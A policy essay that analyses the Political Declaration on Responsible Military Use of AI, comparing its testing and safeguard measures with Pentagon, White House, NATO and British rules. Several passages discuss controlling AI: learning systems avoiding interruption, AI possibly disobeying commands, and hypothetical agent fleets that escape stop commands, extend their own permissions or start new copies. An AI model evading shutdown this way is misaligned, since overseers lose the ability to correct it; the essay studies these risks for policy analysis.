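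Automated grading would reduce the cost, but the grader also makes mistakes and needs testing. A state could also skip some releases, or put new models first into uses where errors do little harm. Measure I permits any of these choices because it lets each state decide what counts as "appropriate and rigorous".

### The test office and its guidance since 2025

The directive relies most on the office of the director of operational test and evaluation. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. His memorandum cited an internal review that found redundant functions not required by law, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff would struggle to oversee major programs.

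The cut halves the staff who check whether operational tests are realistic. It does not abolish the tests, because the military services run most of them. Under the 2023 directive, the same office also sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding and decides when a changed weapon needs more testing. Those duties grow as software updates become more frequent.

The cut came soon after the Pentagon finished new guidance on testing AI. Its operational test office issued a manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and its developmental testers published a guidebook on AI-enabled systems in February 2025. These documents give program offices far more detail than the directive does, but someone has to check whether programs follow them.

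The January 2026 strategy makes their standing less certain. It orders the elimination of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing rules are among the blockers, though the order could instead mean removing obstacles that delay tests, such as a shortage of ranges. Most of the directive's testing rules are only Pentagon policy, so the strategy's waiver board could set them aside. The board can't waive Congress's requirement that major weapons programs complete an initial operational test before full production.

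The White House memorandum of June 2026 is more favorable to testing. It calls for "rigorous security and functionality measures, including testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" for AI across the national security agencies. It gives the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standardized methods for testing AI, including ways to keep checking high-security systems once they are in use. A separate plan for computing resources, due a month earlier, should include an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

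The order assigns the Pentagon's share of the work on test methods to the director of the National Security Agency, which specializes in signals intelligence and cybersecurity. It does not mention the operational test office. The choice makes sense for protecting models against theft and tampering, but the agency has much less experience testing whether crews can use a weapon when they are tired or in bad weather.

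The president's science adviser and the national cyber director review the methods, and officials will publish them only "where appropriate". Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy could look for weaknesses the tests miss. But most endorsing states have no test office as large as America's, and a published method with sample sizes, adversary tactics and rules for retesting would give them much of what measure I lacks.

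## Safeguards, disengagement and deactivation

Even thorough testing misses some faults, some of which appear only in service. Measure J calls for "appropriate safeguards to mitigate risks of failures" in military AI. One example it gives is an ability to notice unintended consequences and prevent them. Another is an ability to respond when a deployed system shows unintended behavior, "for example by disengaging or deactivating" it.

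Suppose a supply program that normally orders about 40 rotor blades a month tries to order 4,000 one morning. A limit on order size detects the problem, and holding the order until a clerk checks it avoids a mistaken purchase. The supply office can then respond by switching the program off and ordering by hand until engineers find the fault.

The declaration doesn't define "disengage" or "deactivate". Presumably a system disengages when it breaks off a particular action, such as an attack, while deactivation turns off the whole system or one of its functions. A drone that disengages from one truck may then look for another, so an army needs to know whether its controls disengage the drone or deactivate it.

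Steene and Jenks write that safeguards can operate during design and development as well as in use. They give the example of space-launch rockets with AI that monitors the flight and triggers self-destruction much faster than people could. A safeguard can therefore use AI and act without a human decision, but it then needs safeguards of its own, since a false alarm would destroy a healthy rocket.

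### How a requirement became an example

Measure J descends from the governable principle, which the Pentagon adapted from the Defense Innovation Board's proposal.

| Text | What to detect and avoid | How to stop a system | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's proposal, 2019 | "unintended harm or disruption" | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | Pentagon AI "should" have both abilities |
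| Governable principle, 2020 | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | The Pentagon "will" build in both |
| NATO principles, 2021 | "unintended consequences" | Steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" | AI applications "will" allow for both |
| February 2023 version | "unintended consequences" | "disengage or deactivate" | States "should" build in both |
| Measure J, November 2023 | "unintended consequences" | "respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating" | Both are examples of safeguards |

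The Defense Innovation Board noted that "harm" could include damage to the Pentagon's own networks or to its ability to make decisions. The Pentagon's word, "consequences", is broader still, because a consequence need not hurt anyone or disrupt anything, and it gives engineers less idea of what to look for.

The Pentagon also shortened the Board's phrase "unintended escalatory or other behavior" to "unintended behavior". The Board had worried about a "flash crash", a stock market term for a sudden collapse caused by automated traders reacting to one another. In a military version, patrol drones from two countries might each move closer whenever the other does, as their designers intended, until one fires. Officials could still call the result unintended behavior, but none of the later texts names escalation as something to guard against.

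The words "human or automated" disappeared too. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board considered requiring that people be able to disable every AI system completely. It decided against this because the Pentagon might already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point. An artillery shell is one example. A stricter rule for AI could have constrained the military, although the Board thought it "not unreasonable" to worry that AI systems might learn to disobey commands. Its wording therefore allowed either a person or the system's own software to stop the system.

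The governable principle still requires some way to stop a system, but Measure J does not. It uses "such as" and "for example" to present the abilities to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system as suggestions. The drafters made this change between February and November 2023 and may have borrowed part of the new wording from NATO. But NATO still required the ability to take steps, and used "such as" only to give examples of those steps.

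The looser wording allows for several good safeguards that involve neither detection nor deactivation, such as giving a drone too little fuel to reach the nearest town. But a government could also field an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop, cite its operators' training as the safeguard, and claim to follow measure J. A critic would have to argue that training alone is not "appropriate" for such a dangerous weapon. That argument is strong, but the government decides which safeguards are appropriate.

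According to the Board, these abilities require designers and users to work out in advance how a system might fail and how much harm each kind of failure could do. In high-risk uses, the system should detect when it is outside the conditions it was built for, and then either ask a person for guidance or halt.

Systems that keep learning are harder to interrupt safely. If engineers reward a delivery robot for finished deliveries, and operators often stop it near a certain gate, the robot may learn to avoid the gate. The Defense Innovation Board cited 2016 research by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that such systems can learn to behave optimally despite interruptions, but the board still called safe interruption "no easy task".

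### The directive's rules for stopping a weapon

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive is more exact. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For example, an operator might send a drone to destroy a truck-mounted radar within 30 minutes, inside a square ten kilometers wide. If the truck leaves the square, the drone must break off the attack or get the operator's input before following it.

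The Department of Defense's 2012 version limited only the timeframe of an engagement. It also allowed a weapon to "seek" an operator's input, where the 2023 version uses "obtain". Under the 2012 wording, a drone that requested instructions and received no reply could arguably continue, because it had sought input. The 2023 wording doesn't allow this, because the drone hasn't obtained any.

Both versions also require "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". These procedures are useful only while the operator can communicate with the weapon, and the directive does not require a permanent link. A person may have no way to intervene after launching an autonomous weapon that is not operator-supervised. If the weapon uses AI, the directive applies the governable principle to it, but the weapon's own software, rather than a person, could disengage it.

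One test in the 2023 version of the directive is whether engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. This matters most for large fleets. If one drone mistakes an ambulance for an armored vehicle, its operator may be able to stop it, but 500 others have the same flaw. The directive doesn't specify how quickly the correction must come. Until engineers have corrected and retested the software, a commander must ground the fleet, restrict its use or accept the risk.

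Measure J includes none of these rules. The declaration also covers AI that never engages targets, such as payroll software, which explains why it has no rule on terminating engagements. That breadth is a weaker reason for leaving out rapid correction, which would suit almost any kind of AI.

### Failure and unintended engagement

Measure J doesn't define "failures", but both versions of the directive define a failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes they list include human error, faulty code, poor communications, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. An operator who misreads the screen can therefore cause a failure even if the weapon has no technical fault.

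The Department of Defense slightly changed its definition of an unintended engagement in 2023. The 2012 version covered force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The new version covers force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, so a missile fired at an unintended target now counts even if it misses.

Both definitions include collateral damage only at "unacceptable levels" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander expects an attack on an ammunition depot to break windows in nearby houses, the broken windows are not an unintended engagement.

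Unlike the 2012 version, the 2023 version also explains what it means to minimize failure. The aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to achieve the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

The explanation is sensible, because the only way to eliminate all risk from a weapon is never to fire it, which would make it useless. But it makes the acceptable risk depend partly on the mission, and the directive does not specify how much more risk an important mission justifies. The word "mitigate" in Measure J is equally flexible.

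### A jammed loitering munition

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an operator launches one to look for rocket launchers. It can fly for 40 minutes, but jamming cuts the link after ten. A command to deactivate can no longer reach it, so any remaining safeguard has to be on board already.

In 2012, the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets when communications were degraded or lost. The rule did not require the weapon to abort, so a munition could continue toward a target that the operator had chosen before the link failed.

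The 2023 directive dropped the rule and mentions degraded communications and jamming only as possible causes of failure. Its category and the general termination rule instead determine what the munition may do.

| What the munition does after losing its link | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a launcher the operator had selected | Allowed | Allowed within the intended time and area |
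| Circles without attacking, then lands | Allowed | Allowed |
| Selects a launcher by itself, as designed | Needs senior approval | Needs senior approval |
| Selects a launcher by itself because of a design flaw | Breaks the lost-communications rule | A failure, but no specific rule against it |

Real weapons have behaved in several of these ways. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the connection, although people piloted them until the final dive. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones that could adjust their flight path after losing the signal. Operators still selected the final targets.

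Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U drone autonomous. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator, even where radio control is impossible. A lost link is a normal operating condition for such a weapon.

After a strike, it can be hard to establish whether a person or the weapon chose the target. A 2021 UN report described how the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, may have attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, according to Just Security. The manufacturer disputes this and says a person carries out the drone's precision strikes. Onboard records of when an operator selected each target would help settle such disputes if the records survived the explosion.

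A rule that the munition must abort its attack whenever it is jammed would be simple and fairly safe for civilians, but it would let an enemy defeat the weapon with a cheap jammer. That vulnerability gives armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous. Other responses also carry risks, since a munition that flies home may reveal its operator's position and one that self-destructs may do so above a village. Measure J would allow a state to treat any of these responses as appropriate.

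### A missile defense in the middle of an attack

Turning a system off is not always safer. Suppose a ship's defensive gun is shooting at six incoming missiles when a sailor notices that it is also tracking a friendly helicopter. If the sailor switches the gun off and the ship has no other defense, all six missiles will get through, compared with an average of 0.6 if the gun stays on and stops nine out of ten.

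It would be better to make the gun ignore the helicopter, or stop the gun from firing in that direction, and keep the rest of the defense running. The directive refers to deactivating "system functions", which fits this solution better than it fits a single off switch. Measure J also allows it, because its examples include disengaging from one target. But engineers have to build the finer control in advance, and crews have to practice with it.

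When an attack is light, leaving all the automatic functions on can be more dangerous than turning some of them off. Patriot crews in 2003, for example, faced few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. Before a voyage, a navy could set the threat level at which the gun may fire automatically. Otherwise, a sailor may have only a few seconds to weigh the risk to the ship against the risk to the helicopter.

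### Harm without a malfunction

Some systems cause harm while working exactly as designed. For example, an army might set its targeting program to recommend only strikes estimated to kill at most two civilians. If officers approved 150 such strikes in a month, each of them lawful, 210 civilians could die even though the estimates were accurate and the software did not malfunction.

Measure J probably does not cover this case. Its safeguards are against "failures", and nothing failed in the ordinary sense. Its first example of a safeguard is the ability to detect and avoid unintended *consequences*, but the second, the ability to respond, applies when a system shows unintended *behavior*. The program's behavior was intended, even if nobody wanted or expected 210 deaths.

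Steene and Jenks support a wider reading, at least for the first example. They write that unintended consequences may result from lawful conduct. On that view, the army should be able to notice the rising total even though each strike was legal. A government could still answer that its officers foresaw and accepted some deaths in every strike, so the consequences were not unintended.

The directive would not clearly help, even if the program counted as part of a weapon system. Deaths that are consistent with the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent are not unintended engagements. The commander could change that by setting a limit for the whole month, such as 50 deaths. Any deaths beyond that would not match the commander's intent, and officers would have a reason to pause the program.

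The Defense Innovation Board's broader discussion of governability applies better to this case. The Board wrote that if operating a system to its full extent may lead to unintended harmful outcomes, the Pentagon "should not use that system". But that sentence was part of the Board's explanation, not of the principle that the Pentagon adopted.

If the program's estimates had been too low, measure J would clearly apply, because the program would have failed at its task. The army would discover this, and know to switch the program off, only by investigating strikes afterward and comparing the real number of deaths with the estimates.

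### Software agents on many machines

It is fairly clear what it means to deactivate a drone, but less clear for AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a logistics command runs 400 copies of an agent on its servers to direct fuel and spare parts. One copy misreads a database and cancels a delivery. Others read its entry, conclude that the road must be closed, and cancel their own deliveries. Measure J applies to these agents, but the directive does not, because they are not weapons.

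Detection is difficult because each agent's decision looks reasonable by itself. The Defense Innovation Board warned that testing all the ways connected AI systems interact "may in fact be impossible". It recommended designing them for isolation or "graceful failure", so that a fault in one part does not bring down the rest. Here, the command could stop agents from acting on one another's entries until a person or a separate program has confirmed them.

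Stopping all 400 agents is also harder than stopping one. If each copy independently has a chance p of receiving and obeying a stop command, the chance that they all stop is p⁴⁰⁰.

| Chance that one copy stops | Average number still running | Chance that all 400 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 1.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 96% |

A stop command that works 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly leave at least one agent running if it were sent to a large enough group. If any agent still running can start new copies, the problem returns.

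The command could reverse the arrangement by giving each agent permission to work for only five minutes at a time. It could then stop them all by not renewing the permissions, and an agent that lost contact would stop by itself. This works only if the agents can't extend their own permissions. An enemy could also halt the whole supply system by disabling the renewal server, the same weakness as in a drone that stops when jammed.

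Even a complete shutdown would not restore the canceled deliveries. To do that, the command needs records of what each agent did and a way to reverse it. Measure J's looser wording helps here, because "respond" can include restoring the orders as well as stopping the software.

### Who holds the switch

Measure J doesn't specify who should be able to stop a system. For American systems, the White House memorandum of June 2026 is meant to deny suppliers that ability. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

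It is unclear whether the approval condition applies to all of these acts or only to modification. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* treats it as covering all of them, so a company could disable a system if the government agreed. If the condition applies only to modification, the company must not be able to disable a system at all.

Either way, the rule covers what a supplier *can* do as well as what it does. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn them off. To take that ability away, the government would have to run the model on computers the company does not control. But the memorandum also accepts "contractual clauses" as a means of compliance, and a company could still shut the model down after signing a contract that forbids it.

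The Next Web points out that the bar applies even if the company has safety concerns about how the military uses its model, and connects the provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies can lose their contracts. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing.

There is a good case for denying suppliers the power to deactivate military AI systems. A ship's crew should not lose its air defense during an attack because a company objects to the war, and the government is responsible for how its forces fight. Measure J likewise places the duty to implement safeguards on states.

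The rule has a drawback, because the supplier may be the first to discover a dangerous fault, perhaps after another customer reports it. If the company learns on a Saturday night that its latest update makes a model misread map coordinates, it needs to be able to reach an official within minutes who can approve a shutdown. The White House memorandum does not set up a procedure for this. It defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks, but none of its published orders uses the term. A classified annex may use it.

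The memorandum defines controllability more usefully, as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. Because this definition covers outcomes and applies even without unintended behavior, it would fit the 150 lawful strikes better than measure J does. It is also firmer, because agencies must assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be" controllable. But corrective action need not include switching a system off, and the definition does not specify who should take it. The memorandum also orders an update of the directive that must be consistent with this policy, so the update could bring the same idea into the rules for weapons.

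An enemy may also try to use the switch. The Department of Defense's 2012 policy was concerned with "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The 2023 version refers to unauthorized parties "interfering with the operation of the system". This broader wording covers an enemy who forges a stop command, which interferes with a drone without taking control of it. If 500 drones obey the same code, an enemy who steals it could ground them all. Separate codes would limit the damage but make it slower to stop the whole fleet after a genuine fault.

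The White House memorandum protects only the US government. Another endorsing state might buy drones that need regular contact with the manufacturer's servers abroad, which could let the manufacturer or its government disable them during a war. The buyer could ask for its own codes and run the software on its own computers, though it might have to pay more or accept an older model. Measure J does not require the buyer to ask for this control, and a drone that only a foreign company can switch off still has a means of deactivation.

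## What endorsing states have promised, and how compliance could be judged

The declaration is not binding and provides for no inspectors, reporting deadlines or penalties. If an endorsing state bought a drone that only a foreign company could switch off, for example, no other state would have the right to inspect the drone or demand an explanation. Whether a state has kept its word is therefore a political judgment, which other governments, parliaments, auditors and journalists have to make from the text and whatever information they can get.

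### "Should" and "will"

The Political Declaration introduces its ten measures with the statement that the endorsing states "believe that the following measures should be implemented". Each measure sets out what "States" in general should do, including those that have not endorsed the text. The endorsing states make their promise after the measures, in six commitments that apply only to them. The first is that they "will" implement the measures.

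An endorsing state therefore can't fairly cite the word "should" to dismiss the measures as suggestions, but its promise is only political. Treaties normally use "shall", which doesn't appear in the declaration. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarizes the text with "requires" and "mandates", which are too strong.

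Seven of the measures (A, C, E, F, G, H and I) call on states to "ensure" a result, while B and D call for "steps" and J for safeguards. An army that takes sensible steps against bias has followed measure D even if some bias remains. But it has not followed measure G, at least on a literal reading, if its analysts still don't understand their targeting program after training.

Only the first two commitments concern a state's own forces, while the other four mainly concern cooperation with other states. The second commitment, to release "appropriate information" about implementation, matters most for judging compliance. States may add new measures that they "find appropriate", but the text has no voting procedure for this.

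The February 2023 version said only that states "should" hold discussions, but it included exports of military AI among the topics, as Inside Unmanned Systems shows. The November text made the discussions a firm commitment and dropped exports. The omission is a loss for countries that import their weapons, since the exporter usually has the test results and data records that several measures depend on.

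Steene and Jenks called the declaration "still only a first step" and wrote that the United States would convene a regular dialogue among endorsing states from early 2024. A later event description on UN Web TV mentions expert exchanges, shared best practices and help for states that need to build capacity. Such meetings could put some pressure on a state that has done nothing, because its officials would have little to present.

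### Measure A and the directive

Under Measure A, states should ensure that their military organizations "adopt and implement" the declaration's principles. A minister can adopt them by signing a document, but implementing them means changing how the armed forces buy, test and use AI. The measure does not call for a new order, a responsible official or a budget to make those changes.

It also refers only to "military organizations", while Steene and Jenks use the broader phrase "military and defense organizations". The difference matters in a country where a civilian agency buys the weapons or a civilian intelligence service runs the targeting software.

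Unlike the declaration, the Pentagon's directive is an order to people inside one organization. A program manager who begins formal development of an autonomous weapon without a required senior review has disobeyed superiors who can stop the program. The directive also assigns duties, such as checking a weapon's test plan, to particular posts, while the declaration assigns its measures only to "States".

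The Pentagon can waive the senior review, but someone inside the building still has to answer for that decision.

### Sorting the vague terms

The two pages of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* use a form of "appropriate" ten times: once in each of six measures, once in the preamble and three times in the commitments. Other terms are just as open to interpretation. They fall into three groups according to what gives them meaning.

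| Source of meaning | Terms | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The level of risk | "appropriate and rigorous" testing (I), "appropriate safeguards" (J), probably "appropriately oversee" (C) and "appropriate care" (E) | Compare how the state treats its own high-risk and low-risk systems |
| National law or organization | "appropriate steps" and "respective obligations" (B), "senior officials" (C), "relevant personnel" (E), "relevant defense personnel" (F) | Look at the state's treaties, laws and chain of command |
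| Nothing in the text | "high-consequence" (C), "sufficiently understand" (G), "appropriate context-informed judgments" (G), "well-defined" (H and I), "critical safety features" (I), "unintended behavior" (J), "appropriate information" (second commitment) | Ask for the state's own definition |

Steene and Jenks explicitly tie effort to the consequences of failure only for measures I and J. The same idea fits oversight and care well enough, but it fits measure G less well because a judgment about whether to trust a target list is either sound or unsound, whatever the stakes.

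Terms that depend on risk set no minimum standard, but they allow comparisons between a state's systems. If a state tests its payroll software for six months and its attack drones for a week, a critic can object without knowing how much testing is enough.

Most of the terms that depend on national arrangements are harmless. They let a country with 5,000 soldiers, for example, do without three American-style under secretaries. The main danger is that a state could define the "relevant" personnel in measure F so narrowly that only a program's own staff may audit it.

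The declaration's undefined terms make compliance hardest to judge, because a government can decide what they mean after something has gone wrong. A government that published its definitions before deploying the systems could avoid the suspicion that it chose them to excuse a failure.

### A strict state and a lax one

The drafters had good reasons for much of this flexibility, since no fixed rule could suit both missiles and accounting software, and states have joined different treaties. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* says the non-binding approach also gives armed forces flexibility and is meant to facilitate military AI within guardrails rather than prohibit it. A text with strict thresholds would probably have attracted fewer than 58 endorsements.

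An obvious objection is that a state can call almost anything it does "appropriate". To test this, imagine two endorsing states that buy the same foreign program for recommending targets. Arden has a 60-page rulebook that names an official for every duty and requires independent tests and a written definition of each system's use. Corvia has a one-page memo in which the defense minister tells the armed forces to follow the ten measures "as appropriate".

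| Measure | What Corvia could offer | Does the measure tell the two apart? |
|---|---|---|
| A | The memo | Only if nothing followed it |
| B | Its usual law-of-war training | No |
| C | A yearly briefing for the deputy minister | Hardly |
| D | A look at the supplier's bias tests | Hardly |
| E | A reminder to be careful | No |
| F | The supplier's brochure | Yes |
| G | A one-hour course | Partly |
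| H | "Support for commanders" | Yes |
| I | A short trial before deployment | Partly |
| J | A button that closes the program | No |

Measures F and H work best for judging compliance because an inspector could ask for specific documents. These would show whether Corvia's staff can examine the program's data sources and whether anyone has written down a use that excludes some tasks. Corvia would clearly fail measures G and I if it had held no training or tests at all, but those measures don't specify how much is enough.

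Arden would fail Measure F, despite its rulebook, if the supplier kept its training data secret. Corvia could pass by switching to a simple program that its own engineers had built and documented, even if that program were worse at finding targets.

The objection therefore holds for most of the measures, but not all. A state can claim to follow most of them while doing very little, though it would fail several if it did nothing. The State Department described them as "10 concrete measures" in a November 2023 press release, quoted by the 315th Airlift Wing of the US Air Force Reserve, but measure F fits that description much better than measure E.

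### NATO's principles

NATO's AI principles are similar to the declaration's measures but firmer. Members "commit to ensuring" that the AI they develop or consider for deployment will follow the alliance's six principles, which NATO describes as a baseline for its members. The lawfulness principle names human rights law as well as the law of war, while the declaration names only the law of war. The reliability principle calls for testing that includes "established NATO and/or national certification procedures", so an outsider can ask whether a system has a certificate and expect a definite answer.

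Unlike the declaration, NATO also has a permanent body for this work, the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The board is a forum for members and, according to NATO, helps turn the principles into practice.

NATO's wording is still vague in places. Members promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and AI that is "appropriately understandable". The board is described as a forum, which does not suggest that it can inspect a member's weapons. The alliance's revised 2024 strategy cites the same six principles, so the detailed rules still have to come largely from national governments.

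### Britain's JSP 936

The United Kingdom, one of the endorsing states, has published such rules in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), an internal directive on military AI. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. By those definitions, all ten of the declaration's measures would be recommendations.

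JSP 936 covers much of the same ground with specific duties:

| Measure | Duty in JSP 936 |
|---|---|
| A | Each major defense organization must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer |
| B | Projects must seek legal advice at the beginning |
| C | A risk rating must determine who approves each use |
| F | Teams must document the origin of all training and test data |
| H | Teams must clearly define the conditions in which the AI will operate |
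| I | Teams must keep training, test and verification data separate, and test old and new behavior after an update |
| J | Users must take a system out of service if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until officials have reviewed it |

The boards of these organizations must also send an annual statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the ministry's second permanent under secretary, one of its most senior civil servants. Corvia would break these rules because it has no responsible officer and no statement.

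The risk rating helps clarify which applications count as "high-consequence" under measure C. Officials combine the likelihood and impact of ethical risks into one of five ratings. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organization concerned, major ones go to a defense-wide body, and severe or critical ones go to the second permanent under secretary or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

But the rating is based on the risk that remains when all safeguards work as intended. Suppose a team rates a strike-planning tool "severe" without safeguards but "moderate" if a second analyst checks each target. The organization can then approve the tool itself. If the second analyst agrees with the first without checking, the real risk is higher than the rating, and the organization has approved a tool that others should have decided on.

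JSP 936 is also less strict than its many "musts" suggest. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that can't meet a requirement may adapt it if they assess and manage the extra risk. It also uses the word "appropriate" dozens of times. For example, CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* quotes the rule that teams must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate", which could mean hourly or yearly.

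The ministry defends this flexibility much as the declaration's drafters do. It considers it impossible to prescribe every role, or every difference between checking AI and checking ordinary software, because the technology and its uses vary so much. Unlike under the declaration, a British official has to decide what is appropriate and keep evidence for the decision, so an auditor can later challenge the reasoning.

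Some British choices also depart from American policy. JSP 936 requires "meaningful human control", a phrase the United States has resisted in UN talks. It also excludes predictive text on commercial messaging services and common office tools whose output carries little risk, an exception the declaration does not make. Both governments can still claim to follow the same ten measures.

### What states have published

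Britain has also reported on how well the rules work in practice. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarizes the first assurance statements and lists 17 organizations with a responsible officer, from the Army to the hydrographic office. Over half of the ministry's organizations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. The ministry called its progress "formative" and said its biggest problem was a shortage of qualified staff. Organizations also needed more consistent contract terms for buying AI.

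This is useful evidence for measure A because it shows that the armed forces have created posts and begun to report on their work. It is much weaker evidence for the other measures, because the ministry did not publish how many AI systems it had, how it rated them, or whether anyone had rejected or halted one. The ministry promised to carry out the report's recommendations, but the published version does not list them.

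The ministry has also released minutes of its AI ethics panel. *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2024) records officials reporting that JSP 936 had been released internally and discussing how the process for urgent purchases might have to change for AI. Minutes like these show that outside experts can question a policy before the public sees it.

The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not available to the general public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of British cards on military AI ethics. Without the toolkit, outsiders can't check whether a project deserved its rating. Burges Salmon, a British law firm, describes a newer handbook from the Defence AI Centre that indicates what evidence the ministry expects from developers and suppliers.

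The United States has also published a great deal, including its ethical principles, a 2021 memorandum on putting them into practice, the 2022 plan for responsible AI and the 2023 directive. All four came out before the November text, so they are some evidence that the Pentagon already had policies that fit the declaration, but not that the declaration changed anything. The same caution applies to Britain, because its ethical principles date from 2022 and neither JSP 936 nor the 2025 report mentions the declaration.

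Published rules let outsiders check what a state has told its own staff to do. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines how the Pentagon's rules for buying software would apply to an imaginary AI targeting program. It finds that the rules explicitly cover AI testing only when read with separate guidance from the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, which the core testing rules don't fully include. A critic who read only the core rules might wrongly conclude that the Pentagon had no policy on AI testing, and a program office might miss the guidance. An analysis of rules also can't show whether real programs follow them.

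### Evidence that would be more convincing

A state could show much more without revealing how its weapons work. It could publish:

- the order that puts the measures into effect, with the posts responsible for each one
- its definitions of terms such as "high-consequence" and "critical safety features"
- its procedures for legal review, testing and retesting
- the number of systems that senior officials approved, sent back or rejected
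- the number of systems in service with a written use, an independent test and auditable records
- the number of systems it suspended, and the general reasons.

For example, a ministry might report that it had 40 AI systems in service, of which 36 had a written statement of their intended use and 30 had passed a test by staff outside the program that bought them. It might also report that officials had sent back five proposals and suspended two systems during the year. An enemy would learn very little from those figures, but a parliament could ask about the ten systems that had not passed an independent test, and check a year later whether that number had fallen. A small force with only two AI systems would have to be more careful, because even a total could reveal something.

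Officials who want a good score could also make the numbers misleading by writing vague definitions of use or counting a brief demonstration as a test. An auditor from outside the ministry, with access to classified records, could examine a sample of systems and publish the overall result. The US Government Accountability Office already does similar work, and readers can learn more about implementation from its findings on unfinished work under the Pentagon's 2022 plan than from the plan itself. The declaration doesn't require such audits, but an endorsing state could treat them as part of the "appropriate information" it has promised to release.
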